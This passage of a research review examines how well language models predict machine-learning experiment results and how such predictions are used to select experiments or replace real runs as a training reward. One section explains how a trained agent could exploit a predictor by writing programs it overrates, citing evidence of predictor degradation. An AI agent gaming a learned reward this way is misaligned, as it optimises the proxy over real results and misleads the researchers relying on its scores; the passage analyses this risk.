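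In the test closest to the other studies, the researchers trained 72 small models and, in half of them, froze part of the model after the first 20% of training, so the visible curves couldn't reveal the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted a loss of 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But every pair tests the same change, with different learning rates, schedules and random seeds, so the result is closer to one correct prediction confirmed repeatedly than to 36 independent ones.

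Forecasting a single research agent's progress from the early part of its run was harder. No method did better than assuming that the agent's best score so far would stay the same.

### What this changes about the 2025 result

Untrained models clearly beat chance on competition programs, changes to those programs and changes to training recipes. In 2025 Wen and colleagues described untrained models as no better than random guessing at comparing research ideas, but that no longer holds for machine learning experiments in general.

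It is tempting to line up 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with 82% for Opus 5.5 and call the difference progress. The first number counts only pairs that the model got right in both orders, and GPT-4.1's averaged accuracy was probably between 57% and 64%. The second number is about whether a score went up or down, with no second idea to compare. A rough conversion puts some of the results on one scale. If predictions and results follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, then

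share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Predictor | Published figure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on two programs | 61.5% of pairs | 61.5% |
| Kimi K3 on changes to programs | R² of 0.13 | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on changes to programs | R² of 0.49 | about 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 on training changes, no records | rank correlation of 0.51 | about 68% |
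| Claude Opus 5 on training changes, with records | rank correlation of 0.77 | about 79% |

These numbers are on the same scale, but the tasks were not equally hard. Bansal and colleagues asked for harmful ideas as well as good ones, and it is easier to tell a bad idea from a good one than to choose between two published ones. Their predictor was also given the current program's score. The competitions are old and public, so a model may have seen in training what worked in them, even though the programs are new. Wen and colleagues' pairs had none of these advantages, and their ideas were whole methods instead of single changes.

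Better models seem to explain some of the improvement. On the same ideas, R² ranged from 0.13 for Kimi K3 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, and Wang and colleagues found an even wider spread among their 13 models without records. Whether an untrained model performs near chance depends heavily on the model.

The models' accuracy probably depends less on seeing the code than one might expect. When Bansal and colleagues removed the edited lines and left only the description of the change, the three strongest models became less accurate, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Of these tests, this one comes closest to judging an idea before implementation, although the models still had the whole program that the idea would modify.

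## Using predictions to choose which experiments to run

A predictor saves compute only if someone acts on its predictions. Usually, this means writing many candidate experiments, ranking them, and running the top one or few. The predictor's accuracy roughly determines how much this improves on running candidates at random, so it helps to estimate this gain before looking at the trials.

### What a given accuracy is worth

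Suppose the predicted and true merits of the candidates are jointly normal (two bell curves that vary together) with correlation *r*. The previous section converted correlations into the share of pairs in the right order. The same formula run backwards turns a pairwise accuracy *p* into a correlation, with the angle in radians:

*r* = sin(π(*p* − 0.5)).

Someone who runs only the top-ranked candidate can then expect

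gain over a random pick = *r* × average merit of the best candidate,

with merit in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best of 16 candidates is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. DeepSeek-V3.2 put 61.5% of program pairs in the right order, which gives a correlation of 0.35 and a gain of about 0.6. The other two accuracies in the table are the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's scores on the 45 pairs that experts also judged and on its full test set.

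| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain from running the top pick of 16 | Gain from running the top three and keeping the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Bansal and colleagues use the same rule to interpret their own results. The idea ranked first by Claude Opus 5.5 should deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for the idea ranked first by Kimi K3.

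The gains in the table can also be expressed as the number of random runs a predictor replaces. Running two random candidates and keeping the better one gains 0.56, so a predictor with 61.5% accuracy saves about one run. At 77% accuracy, it does as well as six or seven random runs. Each candidate added to the list helps less than the one before. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the average merit of the best one by 0.74, and raising it by another 0.74 requires a list of 100.

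Real gains are likely to be smaller than these. The formula requires the accuracy over all pairs, but Zheng and colleagues dropped ambiguous pairs from their test. If a fifth of all pairs were near-ties and the predictor was right on half of them, 61.5% accuracy on the rest would mean 59.2% overall, and the gain from the top pick would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

The formula also assumes that the predictor assigns each candidate a single fixed score. A language model that compares candidates two at a time can rate A above B, B above C and C above A, and no ranking fits those answers. A knockout tournament always produces a winner, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate. With 16 candidates, the best one has to win four rounds, so if it has a 70% chance in each, it wins the tournament 24% of the time.

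One correction goes the other way. The 64.4% and 77% are strict scores, so the accuracies that belong in the formula are somewhat higher.

Finally, the gain is relative to the average candidate. If the average candidate makes the current recipe worse by 0.5 standard deviations, a gain of 0.6 standard deviations improves on the recipe by only 0.1. If all the candidates are small variations on one idea, their results may differ less than those of two runs of the same recipe, so even a perfect ranking would gain almost nothing.

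### A knockout among fifteen candidates

Foster and colleagues at Meta ran the largest trial inside a working agent. They started with AIRA-dojo, a research agent that repeatedly takes its best program so far, writes a modified version and runs it. They changed one step so that the agent writes 15 modified versions at a time and runs only the winner of a knockout tournament judged by a language model, which they call a research preference model. The model compares candidates using their plans and code, along with earlier programs and their scores.

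They tested it on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark built from published machine learning results. They ran each task ten times, with up to 24 hours per run on one H200 chip. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst result of any agent on that task and 1 is the best published result. The same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the candidates and chose among them, so the choices didn't depend on a stronger model.

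| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Language model reads the plans and code | 0.711 |
| Language model also sees results of five-minute pilot runs | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best validation score | 0.748 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows are ceilings that no real agent could reach, because Foster and colleagues counted only the winner's running time toward the 24 hours. Reading alone achieved 42% of the improvement possible under the lower ceiling, and pilot runs achieved 70%.

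These shares agree fairly well with the arithmetic. A correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%, and 0.70 to about 75%. In separate tests on older runs, single frontier models that only read the candidates picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, and an agent that ran five-minute pilots picked it 78.5% of the time. The agreement is partly luck, since those tests used other tasks and stronger models, and a final score isn't a simple sum of individual choices. Still, it suggests that the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

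Both versions also saved time. The agent that chose at random needed all 24 hours to reach 0.684. The reading version reached that score in 14.9 hours and the pilot version in 15.5, even though the pilots slowed it down early on. The language model took 0.66 hours per run to choose by reading, and subtracting that time lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

Guidance improved results, but only slightly compared with the differences between runs. A randomly chosen guided run would beat a randomly chosen unguided run on the same task about 59% of the time. The 95% intervals for the two versions start at 50.7% and 50.2%, just above the 50% that would mean no effect. Even this precision required running 200 chips for 24 hours for each version tested, which explains why larger trials are rare.

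A pilot run is a small experiment that needs finished code, so the better of the two versions, which uses pilots, does not predict results before implementation. Pilots still look like a good use of a few minutes for someone who already has code. The pilots usually trained for less time or on part of the data, and those that used the full data were more reliable. Removing the learning-rate schedule to save time made pilots misleading. Lengthening them from five minutes to four hours raised accuracy only from 78.5% to 84.0%.

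### Two smaller trials

Zheng and colleagues report a much larger speed-up. Their agent, ForeAgent, builds on AIDE, one of the two agents that supplied the programs for their pairs. ForeAgent writes ten candidate improvements, compares them, accepts a verdict only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7, and runs the top candidate. With a 12-hour limit, it reached its peak performance six times as fast as AIDE and considered 3.2 times as many programs. It also beat 6% more of the human contestants in the original competitions.

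This trial covered five tasks with three runs each, compared with 20 tasks and ten runs each in Meta's. Zheng and colleagues had already used three of the five tasks to study the predictor. The time an agent takes to reach its peak is also noisy, because one lucky program early in a run can shorten it by hours. I expect a repeat on more tasks to give a result closer to Meta's 1.6 than to six.

An agent that writes ten candidates instead of one might do better just because it considers more options, even without the predictor's help. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) separated this effect from the predictor's. It used a loop published by Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits NanoChat's training code, trains the model for a fixed time, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Each version had five runs of 100 experiments, and each experiment lasted 30 minutes.

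| How the agent chose each experiment | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Write one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Write several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Write several and run the predicted best | 8.4% |
| The same, with records of similar past changes | 10.7% |

Writing more candidates didn't help by itself, so the 1.5-point gain in the third row comes from the predictions. Records of past changes added another 2.3 points, and the version with records beat the version without them in all five runs. Much of the early gain came from one change, a smaller batch size, which the agent found sooner when it had several candidates to choose from.

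The full method also improved accuracy on an image classification task by 2.85%, against 2.10% for the ordinary loop, and cut the error on a forecasting task by 54.0%, against 40.1%. It matched the ordinary loop's final result after 54 experiments on the first task and 63 on the second, instead of 100. These results don't separate the effect of prediction from that of memory. The budget also counts only training runs, not the language model's computation, and each choice among five candidates takes 20 comparisons.

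### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

The previous section described how past records help Claude Opus 5 rank changes to a training recipe. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the better ranking leads to better choices. They divided their test experiments at random into groups of 16, let each method choose three, and measured the regret:

regret = best gain among all 16 − best gain among the three chosen.

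If the best of the 16 gains 0.020 and the best of the three chosen gains 0.017, the regret is 0.003. The results are averaged over 200 repetitions of the division. The regret does not depend on the other two choices, which suits someone who will keep only the best result.

The units differ between settings, so the table gives the fraction by which each method reduces average regret compared with random choice. "Similar past changes" and ridge regression are the simple methods from the previous section.

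| Setting | Similar past changes | Ridge regression | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small text model | 86% | 84% | 79% | 95% |
| Training a diffusion text model | 84% | 50% | 71% | 96% |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 53% | 48% | 45% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 49% | 63% | 47% | 80% |
| Making a model run faster | 62% | 52% | 16% | 41% |

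Records cut Opus 5's regret by 58% on average. But in the last setting, both simple methods made better choices than Opus 5 did with the same records, even though Opus 5 had ranked the whole set of changes far more accurately. A ranking can have a high rank correlation because it orders the bad and middling candidates correctly, which doesn't help someone pick the best one.

Using records only from other language models reduced average regret by 52%. Most of that reduction came from two of the five target models. For a third, Marin, the records did not help, and regret went from 0.00074 to 0.00079 bits per byte.

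Some of the large percentage reductions are small in absolute terms. On the Qwen3 recipe, records cut Opus 5's regret by 78%, but only from 0.00094 to 0.00021, and two runs of the unchanged recipe typically differ by several times 0.00094. Random choice had a regret of 0.0151, so most of the saving came from using a capable predictor, even without records. Each experiment also ran only once, so the "best" of 16 partly reflects luck, which no predictor can foresee.

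Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer search on the small text model. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received sixteen new candidates and chose three, using the results of its earlier choices. Compared with Opus 5 starting without records, starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other settings raised it by 11.6%. These figures exclude any advantage Opus 5 had over random choice. The five simulated searches overlap heavily because they all drew their candidates from one pool of 231 finished experiments.

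Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, roughly 5% of the cost of a typical experiment in the collection. Producing the records takes far more compute. At this setting's average of 18 chip-hours per experiment, 244 records take about 4,400 chip-hours, compared with about 430 for the 24 experiments chosen in one search. Collecting the records for one such search would not be worthwhile, but a laboratory that has already run the experiments only needs to store the records to reuse them.

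### Judgment late in a search

An agent's first improvements are often easy to find, but later ones have to build on its earlier changes. Ji and Ding measured how this affects prediction, using public logs from AutoSOTA, an agent that tries to improve the code of published papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of its changes helped, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by an average of 0.3%.

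Ji and Ding built 366 pairs of proposed changes from these logs, most with one that worked and one that didn't, and had language models choose between them. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the pair. Early in a search, 82.8% of these verdicts were right, but the share fell to 56.9% after three or more successful changes. Over the same span, the share of pairs on which the models gave a consistent verdict rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this pattern the confidence cliff. By the formula above, such a fall in accuracy would cut the gain from the top pick of five candidates from about 1.0 standard deviation to 0.25.

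Later choices may simply be harder, as Ji and Ding acknowledge, but accuracy on them rose to 83.5% when the models saw the few past attempts most similar to each candidate and whether each had worked. Showing the models the entire history raised accuracy only to 70.8%. An agent that keeps choosing experiments for days therefore seems to need a good way to look up its own past results. Without one, a predictor that does well on the first few choices may not stay reliable.

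### Using predictions as a training reward

Researchers can also use the predictions to train the agent, not just to choose its experiments, so that not every training attempt needs a real run. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, replaced most of the real runs with predicted scores.

Their agents were Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained on past data science competitions using GRPO, described earlier, and each group contained programs for one task. The predictor was a copy of the same Qwen model that stayed unchanged while the agent trained, so the agent couldn't just be copying a stronger model. The scores below are average percentiles on the human leaderboards of competitions that the agents hadn't trained on.

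| Reward during training | Chip-hours, 4B | Score, 4B | Chip-hours, 9B | Score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and about 10% real runs, corrected | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement that real runs did, for less than a third of the computing. Adding a few real runs without correction helped only slightly, with scores of 13.5 and 16.8. With two corrections, the agents did at least as well as those trained entirely on real runs, for a third of the computing. I read this as a tie, because it would be surprising if an agent learned more from estimates than from the results they estimate.

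The corrections rest on splitting each prediction into three parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise.

Noise mostly averages out over many attempts because it is different each time, whereas bias pushes the agent in the same direction at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, bias limits how good the agent can get, however long it trains.

To reduce the bias, they fit a curve from predicted scores to real ones, using the programs that have both, and pass every prediction through it. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.6, the predictor's 0.8 becomes 0.6. They refit the curve as training goes on. To limit the noise, they give groups with real scores more weight than groups with predicted ones:

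weight of a real group = 1 + (current squared error / squared error after warm-up).

A group with predicted scores has a weight of 1. The weight of a group with real scores starts at 2 and rises to 3 if the predictor's squared error doubles, so training relies more on real results when the predictor gets worse.

The agent could learn to write programs that the predictor overrates. Suppose the predictor gives 0.8 both to a plain program that really scores 0.8 and to a fashionable one that really scores 0.4. The curve adjusts both predictions to about 0.6. The agent still gets the same reward for both, and if fashionable programs are easier to write, it will write more of them. Only real runs can rank the plain program higher, because the curve's only input is the predicted score.

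Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on agents exploiting predictors, but their experiments compare final scores and don't measure exploitation, so the shortfall with predictions alone could come from exploitation or from ordinary errors. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence. Their predictor became much less accurate as the proposing model trained on its predictions, unless they kept adding new real results. The confidence cliff has a different cause, because nobody trained the AutoSOTA agent on the judges' verdicts.

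A predictor's mistakes also do more harm in training than in selection. If it selects a bad experiment, the agent wastes one run, and the measured score reveals the error. Rewarding a bad experiment during training makes the agent more likely to propose others like it. Including a few real runs throughout training seems to be the minimum precaution, and both groups found that doing so helped.

### What screening can lose

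A common worry is that a predictor will reject the surprising ideas that matter most, but this happens only if it ranks unusual ideas lower than ordinary ones. Suppose one idea in a hundred is a breakthrough, and the predictor scores breakthroughs no differently from ordinary ideas. Someone who can run only ten experiments will then find breakthroughs as often with the predictor as by choosing at random.

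Screening ideas by prediction might discard large improvements. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large effects, which wouldn't change a ranking if every prediction were too small by the same factor. But Opus 5.5 also predicted that the stronger regularization in the dog breed program would hurt performance when it actually helped, so a screen would have rejected it. None of the selection trials reports how many large improvements were among the rejected candidates, though Foster and colleagues' ceilings show that better candidates were often available.

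Crude rules for skipping experiments would miss more improvements than a good predictor does. Ji and Ding found that 87% of the changes their agent kept belonged to families that had also produced failures. In one run, lowering the weight decay (a setting that keeps a model's weights small) from 0.2 to 0.15 made the score worse, but raising it then improved the score three times in a row, up to a weight decay of 0.35. An agent that stopped adjusting weight decay after the first failure would have missed all three improvements.

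Failed experiments also provide useful data. When Ji and Ding removed the failures from the records they showed their models, accuracy late in a search fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. Removing the successes instead lowered it to 76.1%. Explanations of why a change had failed made the predictions worse, perhaps because many of the explanations were guesses. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping records of experiments that didn't help.

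Screening gradually removes this kind of data, and the predictor can then stay wrong about a whole class of experiments indefinitely.

A simple remedy is to run some of the rejected candidates anyway. Using the predictor with a correlation of 0.44 to choose the top one of 16 candidates gains 0.77 standard deviations. If every tenth run went to a random candidate instead, the average gain would drop to about 0.69. That loss is small, and the random runs would provide an unbiased check on the predictor, including how often it rejects good candidates. Wang and colleagues leave open how an agent should balance immediate improvement against learning for later choices.

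### The pace of AI research

Choosing experiments well matters most if a shortage of good experiments limits progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, a laboratory that chooses its experiments well makes more progress with the same chips. TasteVal's measure of taste rests on the same reasoning.

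Meta's trial suggests a speed-up of about 1.6 in the search itself, but a whole research program would speed up by less. Suppose half of a laboratory's time goes to work that selection doesn't shorten, such as large final training runs and safety tests. Making the other half 1.6 times as fast gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.6) ≈ 1.23,

or 23% more progress in the same time. And a laboratory's researchers already choose their experiments with some care, while the agent in Meta's baseline chose among its candidates at random. The extra gain over existing practice could be much smaller.

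The trials also used far smaller experiments than those that shape a frontier model. They were limited to competition programs, single-chip training runs, and language models with fewer than 200 million parameters, apart from Wang and colleagues' tests on finished or partly trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. Choosing experiments by prediction would save more compute when one experiment takes thousands of chips. But a laboratory has fewer records of such experiments, and no published trial has tested predictions at that scale.

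According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organizational investment.

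A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His emphasis differs from that of the October account, but both can be true if AI's help has only kept progress steady as further gains got harder to find. The October account is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured index, while the November one rests on an executive's judgment in an interview.

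Neither account isolates the choice of experiments from coding, debugging and other work AI does. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* comes closer, reporting that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. METR's assessment earlier in the year found no evidence that laboratories relied on agents for budget decisions. Agents that allocate computing have to judge which experiments deserve it, even if no one asks them for an explicit prediction. A laboratory could test how well they do this by randomly assigning some of its computing to agents and the rest to its usual process, then comparing the improvements per chip-hour.
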